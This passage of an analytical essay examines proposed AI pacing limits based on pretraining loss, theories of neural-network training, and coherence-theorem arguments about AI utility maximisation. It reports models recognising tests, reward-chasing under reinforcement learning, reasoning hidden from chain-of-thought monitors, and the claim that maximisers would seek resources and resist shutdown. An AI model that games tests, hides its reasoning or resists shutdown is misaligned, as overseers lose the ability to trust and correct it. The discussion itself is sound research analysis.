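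He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, using loss and other measurements, and stay within it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the tools that monitor chains of thought. Further limits would follow.

The history Pachocki describes is evidence that loss and ability improve together, but it is weak evidence about the loss at which a particular ability appears. He acknowledges that nobody could have been sure in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the pairing describes past models and has not passed a test on other models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics, since many things about the models were improving over the same period. One way to test this would be to give base models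 with different losses the same later training and compare the results.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different training data and test sets, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also does not reflect advances outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases ability without reducing loss.

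The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the loss floor for OpenAI's test set. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same reduction removes 55%. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence, so the same reduction does not always mean the same amount of progress.

### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

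Two days after OpenAI released its figures, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A reduction of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

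Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the excess loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's reduction is smaller than the last. An excess of 0.50 that shrinks by 20% a year falls by 0.10 in the first year and by 0.08 in the second. The acceleration does not refute these laws, because each one describes a single training recipe and OpenAI's recipe changed over these years, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong.

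Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. He says automation played a smaller part, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

A change in priorities may also have contributed to the slow early decline in loss. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI's progress came mostly from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. The early trend therefore partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to build and release, and it probably understates how fast loss could have fallen if pretraining had been the priority.

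Changes in training data make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, so adding similar code to the training data could reduce this loss without improving general ability as much. OpenAI has not said how much of the decline comes from such changes. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models and training methods. Patel and Han used task scores for this comparison because they did not think losses on a fixed dataset were comparable between models trained on different data.

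Some of the acceleration may be a measurement artefact. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern about the shape of the curve. Thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900. If the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the new one splits it into 900 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, although the model predicts the file equally well.

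The switch could have hidden progress in the early years if OpenAI did not correct for it. An early decline of 0.044 a year instead of 0.022 would reduce METR's ratio from 7.1 to about 3.5. But a switch in 2024 cannot explain why loss has fallen so quickly since February 2026.

Benchmark results show capabilities improving faster at a time when the loss of OpenAI's models was hardly changing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind it, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI notes that around the same time, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and models began to use more computing power when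 answering.

The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note about this difference. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. This could matter because loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while a benchmark score can depend on thousands of tokens of reasoning. METR says the note had less review than its usual reports.

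### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

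IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's version of the index. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. This result does not depend much on which version of the index is used, because Epoch AI's public version gives o3 a similar score of 147.

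The same table also contains evidence that lower loss goes with greater capability. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. But from GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changes and the score rises by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, 22 points would be about a year and a half of progress, if the two versions of the index have the same scale. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

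Kaplan also invoked Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer under a loss limit would benefit from a model that was more capable than its loss indicated. The developer could, for example, leave text resembling the test set out of pretraining and train the model on it in a later stage. Pachocki acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur the line between stages of training, which would make this evasion harder to detect.

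A limit on loss could also push developers towards heavier use of reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this a risk because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or behave in other unintended ways. He notes that in Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining had lower automated misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he cautions that newer models are also better at recognising tests, so the decline may not reflect better behaviour. According to Lorica, Anthropic also raised the problem that laboratories could use a pause in pretraining to develop better training methods.

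### Using loss with other measures

If a laboratory keeps the data, tokenizer, test set and later training the same, a lower loss is a good sign that the next model will be stronger, and if performance on a task has followed a clear trend, it may continue to do so. The evidence does not support using loss to rank models with different training recipes, even when the same company made them, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show.

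Using the same test set and tokenizer solves only part of the problem. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the two models predict OpenAI's code about equally well. Their training data may differ, in which case Patel and Han's objection applies to any conclusion about general ability. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss in bits by the length of the original file in bytes instead of by the number of tokens. This would correct for differences in tokenizers but not in training data.

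Despite these problems, loss has some advantages over other measures. Benchmarks become outdated, and Pachocki notes that those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, while loss continued to distinguish between models. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, and many used far fewer.

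Loss may also be relevant to monitoring. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it in a readable chain of thought. A capability index measures what a model achieves with all of its reasoning, so it may not show how much is hidden. Loss does measure what the model can do without writing anything out first, but nobody has shown that monitoring fails at a particular loss.

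Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan wants benchmarks of fully trained models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also suggests placing external auditors inside companies and delaying the use of a new model to build its successor. In the worked example, even a simple rule that applied to any model with a loss below 0.88 or a capability score above 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3, while either threshold alone would have missed one of them.

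## Can a theory with false assumptions still be trusted?

Scaling laws describe the results of training and assume little about how it works. Other theories start from the training process itself but rely on idealisations, so the case for trusting them rests mostly on how accurate their predictions are. Friedman defended this kind of support. Researchers have tested four of these theories in detailed experiments.

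All four concern gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. Each step calculates the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A learning rate, or step size, that is too small wastes computing power, and one that is too large can make the loss grow without limit. Most developers use stochastic gradient descent or a variant, which calculates each gradient from a random batch of examples, so the gradients are slightly noisy.

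### Copying a learning rate from a small model

Trying many learning rates on a very large model costs too much, so developers want to find the best one on a small model and reuse it on the large one. This often fails with standard settings. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted about tenfold as its width rose from 256 to 8,192 units.

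Their remedy, maximal update parametrisation (μP), comes from a theory of infinitely wide networks. They explain the idea with a sum of n random numbers. The typical size of the sum grows as √n, so a multiplier that keeps it fixed has to shrink as 1/√n. If the best multiplier is 0.2 for 100 numbers, it is 0.02 for 10,000, and copying 0.2 would make the result ten times too large. If we instead write the multiplier as α/√n, the best α is 2 in both cases, so we can copy it. μP rewrites a network's learning rates and initial weights in a similar way, so that a training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

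In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7% as much computation as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, while one trained with GPT-3's original settings reached 2.03. But the two large models differed in more than their settings. The one with the original settings had a different attention mechanism by mistake, and the team trained the μP model at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging. Other tests give clearer evidence that μP matters. For example, when the team copied settings between translation models without μP, training diverged.

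Yang and colleagues called their success a theoretical puzzle. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but if its loss also matched, nobody would need the large model. The theory describes infinite width and does not explain why the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, checked the theory's premises during the training of language models. They start from an identity for a single layer:

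relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio compares how strongly the latest weight changes line up with a layer's inputs to how strongly the weights themselves do. μP assumes that this ratio grows as the square root of the width. If a layer is 16 times as wide, the ratio would be four times as large, so the relative change in the weights should be a quarter as large. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter, this means dividing the learning rate by 16.

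The assumption held only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks, which then needed the same relative change in their weights. In this example, the change μP prescribed was therefore four times too small for the wider layer.

Learning rates still carried over in many experiments because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. In the usual version, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. The shrinking eventually balances the growth caused by training, and the relative change per step settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). If a developer divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, the relative change falls to a quarter, as μP prescribes. If the developer also multiplies λ by 16, which is known as independent weight decay, the relative change eventually settles at the same level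 at both widths, cancelling μP's adjustment. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates carried over well with independent weight decay and poorly when λ was left alone.

They trace the failed assumption to the size of the batch. A training step changes a layer's response to one example partly because of that example and partly because of all the others. If the examples' gradients are unrelated, the combined effect of the others is about √(B/C) times the effect of the example itself, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and C is the number of inputs to the layer. With their batch of 1,048,576 tokens and at most 6,144 inputs per layer, the factor is at least 13. The assumption holds early in training because the gradients are strongly related then.

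μP still helps by making the first updates smaller, like a warm-up period. Kosson and colleagues could sometimes replace it with an explicit warm-up in which the learning rate rose exponentially, although this needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Their experiments all used AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay.

### Convex theory for a loss that is not convex

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A bowl has this shape. Convex functions are easy to analyse because going downhill from any point leads towards the lowest level. The loss of a neural network is not convex, but *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that a theorem about convex functions closely matches how language models respond to learning-rate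 schedules.

A schedule changes the learning rate during training. One popular schedule keeps it constant and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops suddenly. The theorem gives an upper limit on how far the loss can be above its minimum at the end of a run. For a given schedule, the limit has the form

P/γ + Qγ

where γ is the base learning rate that the schedule scales up or down. P depends on how far the starting point is from the minimum, and Q on the size of the gradients. The limit is lowest when γ = √(P/Q). Nobody knows the distance or the gradient bound for a real model in advance, but if the gradient bound is constant, both affect the best γ by the same factor under every schedule. They cancel when a developer compares two schedules.

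The limit showed the same sudden drop during cooldown as real loss curves. It also suggests a reason why cooldown helps. With a constant learning rate, the limit contains a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run, from about 3.5 at 50,000 steps to 3.9 at a million. A cooldown that takes up a fixed fraction of the run removes this growth.

Schaipp and colleagues then used the theorem to choose learning rates. It predicts that the best base rate doubles if the cooldown lasts the entire run instead of the final fifth. Experiments with a 124-million-parameter model matched this almost exactly, and the longer cooldown reduced the final loss from 2.9660 to 2.9535. The theorem also implies that a developer who doubles the length of a run should cut the learning rate to 52.5% of its earlier value. In models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, this lowered the loss by about 0.01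 compared with keeping the earlier rate. Achieving the same gain by training longer would have taken about 6% more steps.

Besides convexity, the theorem assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while the language models were trained with AdamW. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for the match, but they found that it is sensitive to what they assume about gradient size. When they assumed that the gradients shrink towards zero during training, the sudden drop largely disappeared from the theoretical curve. Researchers can therefore check whether the gradients shrink this way in a new model before they rely on the theorem there.

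### Training at the edge of stability

Classical theory also gives a rule for how large a step can safely be. The loss ½ax² has curvature a and its minimum at x = 0. Its gradient is ax, so a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηa)x. If a is 20 and η is 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, and x jumps from side to side while getting closer to zero. If η is 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and after 20 steps x is 38 times as far from the minimum as when it started. In general, x converges to the minimum only if a is less than 2/η.

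A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its sharpness is the greatest of these curvatures. The classical rule therefore requires a sharpness below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured sharpness while training many kinds of network with the full dataset at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

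The theory correctly predicted that the parameters would begin to oscillate with growing swings once the sharpness passed 2/η. For a common variant of gradient descent with a momentum setting β, the formula puts the boundary at (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there too. But the theory was wrong in implying that the swings would grow forever.

Following the rule would have required many more training steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained one image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping 2/η above that peak requires a learning rate η below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

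The classical rule fails because it treats the loss as a perfect quadratic, whereas the curvature of a real loss changes as the parameters move. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple function that behaves the same way and proves why its sharpness ends close to 2/η. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general explanation by Damian and colleagues, in which large swings along the sharpest direction push the parameters towards flatter regions and so reduce the sharpness. Later work built on this explanation to predict the parameters' path, and the predictions closely matched experiments. The exact 2/η result applies only to training on the full dataset. With random batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value.

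### The information bottleneck

The information-bottleneck theory was an attempt to explain why trained networks do well on new examples. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A layer's activity has 12 bits of information about the input if it reveals which of 4,096 equally likely inputs produced it, but only 1 bit if it just narrows the possible inputs to one half of them.

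Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that training has two phases, in which the network first fits the data and its layers then compress the input by discarding information about it. They attributed the compression to the noise of stochastic gradient descent and argued that compression helps networks generalise, or do well on new examples.

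Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. The network used an activation function called tanh, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. They then switched to ReLU, a widely used function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Information about the input rose throughout training in the ReLU layers, with no compression phase.

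They explained the difference with a network of three neurons. To calculate the information, researchers sort each unit's output into bins, such as 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. If the weight on the input is small, the outputs fall into a few bins near zero. A larger weight spreads them over more bins, and the measured information rises. A very large weight pushes nearly every output close to −1 or 1, into just two bins, and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. But tanh never gives two different inputs exactly the same output, so the exact output still identifies the input, and the compression comes from the binning rather than the network.

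Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the noise of random batches causes compression and whether compression leads to good generalisation. Compression was about the same when they removed the noise by using the full dataset at every step. They found some networks that generalised without compressing and others that compressed without generalising well. In line with part of the original intuition, when some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the network discarded information about them, but it did so while fitting the data instead of in a later phase.

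Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. It was reasonable to dispute this, because both teams' results depended on approximations. A later version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper, reprinted in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still reports two phases. Subsequent research has mostly favoured the critics. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), a review by Geiger concluded that compression is more likely to be absent, and Lorenzen and colleagues saw it consistently only in the output layer.

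### Right predictions from wrong mechanisms

Each theory made at least one prediction that held and one that failed.

| Theory | False or doubtful premise | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP | Width is very large, even compared with the batch | The best learning rate can carry over to wider models | Wider layers need smaller relative updates throughout training |
| Convex theory | The loss is convex | The loss drops in the cooldown, and best learning rates differ between schedules as predicted | After a mid-run cut in the learning rate, the loss fell more slowly than predicted |
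| Classical step-size rule | The loss is quadratic near the current parameters | Growing oscillations begin at a sharpness of 2/η | Training then diverges |
| Information bottleneck | Binned activity shows what information the network keeps | Networks with tanh show a compression phase | The phase is general, comes from noise and explains generalisation |

A theory can make a correct prediction while being wrong about the mechanism, because different mechanisms can have the same effect. For learning rates to carry over from narrow to wide networks, both probably need to change their outputs at about the same relative rate. μP's adjustment would achieve this if its alignment assumption held throughout training, but after the assumption fails, independent weight decay achieves it instead. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates also carried over to some extent without weight decay,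 because the weights then keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate. An experiment that tests only whether learning rates carry over therefore cannot show which mechanism is responsible.

Telling the mechanisms apart takes a further experiment that changes something that would affect the result differently under each one. Kosson and colleagues changed the form of weight decay, and Saxe and colleagues removed the noise. Diaz-Rodriguez recommends changing the factor that should affect the result if the proposed mechanism is right, and adding negative controls, which are changes that should make no difference.

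Friedman's critics pointed out that the reason for a theory's success matters once conditions change. For these theories, the conditions include the optimiser, the batch size and the type of network. A developer who took μP's explanation literally would shrink a wide model's relative updates for the whole run and probably end up with a poor learning rate. Kosson and colleagues expect that Muon, a newer optimiser, may keep the alignment of updates low and constant. If so, neither μP's original argument nor their own account of AdamW would apply unchanged. There is less reason to trust the convex theorem under new conditions, because nobody has identified why it works. Developers can test its predictions on a small version of a new system with little compute, but the predictions could still fail at a much larger scale.

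The edge of stability shows that a failed prediction can also be useful. Classical theory predicted that training would diverge once the sharpness exceeded 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Training succeeded anyway, but the boundary was correct, so researchers who kept the theory knew where to look for whatever was preventing divergence.

### Standards for a theory of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training comparable to mechanics in physics. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Fundamental here means that the theory should start from a basic description of how a network trains. Researchers may use unexplained assumptions for now, but should eventually derive them. Humble means that the theory should come with a clear account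 of where it stops working, as theories in physics do.

These standards are stricter than Friedman's, since a good record of prediction satisfies only some of them. μP is predictive and useful, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that its theory describes an asymptotic limit and does not fully explain its success. They cite evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and roughly determine the best learning rate. If this is right, it would help solve the puzzle that Yang and colleagues described. Work on the edge of stability has come closer to meeting the standards because it progressed from a measurement to a mechanism and then to new quantitative predictions. But nobody has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues still expect some version of the information-based view to prove right, once researchers can show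 how training carries out the compression.

Many theorists believe that real networks approximate infinitely large ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They say it would be refuted by evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that developers cannot get in any other way. The findings on μP do not refute the hypothesis, but they suggest that the choice of limit matters. A theory in which width grows while the batch stays fixed describes networks much wider than their batches, but language models usually have batches larger than their width. Simon and colleagues discuss limits in which two quantities grow together at a fixed ratio, and such a limit may fit real training better.

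Simon and colleagues also respond to people who doubt that such a theory is possible or worth the effort. Some skeptics point out that capable researchers have tried for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks have only recently provided so much to measure, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points make past failure weaker evidence against the project, but they give little reason to expect success.

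Another doubt is that the systems we understand theoretically are far simpler than a large language model. The reply is that theories of small parts can already help. μP, one of the main examples, supports this reply, but it also shows that a partial theory can be useful for years while its explanation is mostly wrong.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, and they think both are necessary. Some critics say that a theory of training is too detailed to capture the high-level behaviour that matters. For now the gap between theories of training and the study of behaviour is very wide, and none of the four theories predicts what a trained model will do when a user gives it a task. Simon and colleagues also disagree with critics who want a theory of data instead of a theory of training. They think the field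 needs both, because what a network learns depends on the structure of its data.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that to oversee AI systems, people need a theory they can read. The second reply looks the weakest, given the recent mathematical results of OpenAI's models. But a proof by an AI system would not remove the problem with μP. It took measurements on real language models to show that one of μP's premises failed soon after training began, even though its theorems about infinite width were never in question.

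## Do coherence theorems show that capable AI will maximise expected utility?

In an older argument about AI risk, people use theorems about rational choice to argue that very capable AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike the theories of training in the last section, this argument requires no knowledge of how developers trained the AI. People who make it usually add that a maximiser would seek resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

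### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these theorems in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. The notation X ≽ Y means that an agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem assumes four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

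| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z |
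| Continuity | A small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome ω a number such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ X(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ Y(ω)u(ω)

Here X(ω) is the probability of outcome ω in lottery X, so each sum is an expected utility. The utility function u is unique apart from its scale and zero point (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

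Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a book and a book to nothing. We can set the utility of the holiday at 1 and of nothing at 0. The axioms guarantee exactly one probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the book and a chance p of the holiday (and otherwise nothing), and this p is the book's utility. If p is 0.3, we could also write the utilities of nothing, the book and the holiday as 32, 62 and 132, but the book will always be 30% of the way from nothing to the holiday. This theorem therefore gives more information about the agent than the ranking theorem in the first section, which fixed only the order of the numbers.

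A result of this kind, called a representation theorem, proves that an agent's choices obey certain axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising some quantity. The agent doesn't have to calculate this quantity or contain anything like it. The theorem also doesn't show what happens to an agent that violates an axiom, so the claim that such an agent loses something needs a separate argument.

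### Money pumps

The usual argument is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Suppose it starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. It pays a cent to get a quince, another to get a pear and a third to get an apple. It then has an apple again but only 97 cents, and after 33 such rounds it has an apple and one cent.

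The agent could have refused every trade and kept its dollar. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Trading in a circle is dominated if the agent cares only about fruit and money, but not if it also enjoys the trades themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a similar argument for independence. In a well-known experiment, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u($1m) > 0.45 × u($5m), which contradicts the second preference.

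To turn this into a money pump, suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets nothing or plays for a prize. A switch sets the prize to either the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, the person faces a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a cent to move the switch to the larger prize. If they win the toss, they now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another cent to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, they would have had more money if they had left the switch alone.

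### The argument about advanced AI

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving AI systems would be driven to represent their goals as utility functions. Yudkowsky's essay makes a related case that expected utility is the natural way to describe any agent that doesn't visibly defeat its own aims. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reconstructs their shared reasoning in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), roughly as follows:

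1. Coherence theorems show that any agent not describable as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be describable as maximising expected utility.

Omohundro goes further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he expects a maximiser to acquire resources as a subgoal because most goals are easier to achieve with more of them. Later researchers tried to prove theorems about this kind of power-seeking, and those theorems need their own premises.

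Yudkowsky was more careful than the numbered version suggests. In a footnote, he describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem "ought to exist", rather than as real coherence theorems. He offers expected utility as an interim answer that should hold approximately and by default. But he also writes that a large family of theorems points to expected utility, like spotlights on a single structure, and he names the complete class theorem as the real argument.

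### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley objects that the first premise is false. He reviewed the results that people had called coherence theorems and found that none of them establishes the premise.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not give premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they maximise some expected utility | It does not concern dominated strategies |
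| Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other axioms; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | They do not concern dominated strategies |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs, not preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can offer an agent bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
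| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

This argument clearly rests on theorems that don't prove its conclusion, and some of its critics also misread what the theorems prove. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. But it also says the theorem shows that other agents or the environment can exploit any decision process that does not maximise expected utility.

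The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. Suppose a farmer has three policies. The first has a utility of 5 in both wet and dry years, the second has 1 in wet years and 8 in dry ones, and the third has 7 in wet years and 1 in dry ones. None of them dominates another. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the expected utilities are 5, 4.5 and 4, so the first policy is best. The second is best if dry years are common enough, and the third is best if wet years are.

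To prove the general result, mathematicians plot every policy, including those that choose at random, as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each circumstance. For any undominated policy, they can then draw a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that touches the set of points at that policy. The slope of the line gives the probabilities for which that policy is best. The proof requires completeness because each coordinate must be a single number, and an agent that can't compare some outcomes has no single utility function from which to calculate it.

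### Options that an agent cannot compare

Completeness can fail even when an agent has no trouble choosing. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make it prefer that pot. But in Thornley's example, an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. He calls this a preferential gap.

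Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) holds that agents need complete and transitive preferences to be able to choose actions. Thornley replies that an agent with a gap in its preferences can choose arbitrarily. If it tosses a coin between the egg and the album, we can't tell whether it is indifferent or has a gap until we see whether an extra dollar changes its behaviour. The way researchers collect data can hide this difference and make preferences look complete. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the people who supply preference data for training AI generally have to pick one of two answers and cannot report that the answers are incomparable.

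Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't compare either with B. Decision theorists can describe such preferences with a set of utility functions, an approach that *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) traces through earlier work. One function might assign 6 to A, 5 to A-minus and 2 to B, and another might assign them 3, 2 and 8. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher.

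Suppose the agent holds A and a dealer offers B in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The dealer then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again. If it does, it has traded the egg and a dollar for the egg alone. This can happen even if the agent knew both offers in advance.

The agent's preferences don't force it to do this. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A, it therefore refuses A-minus and keeps the album. It never preferred A-minus to the album, so following this rule doesn't make it worse off by its own standards.

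He also proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between B and C, preferring B. The rule would make it act against that preference only by forbidding B for being worse than A. But then C, which is worse than B, would also be worse than A by transitivity. The agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

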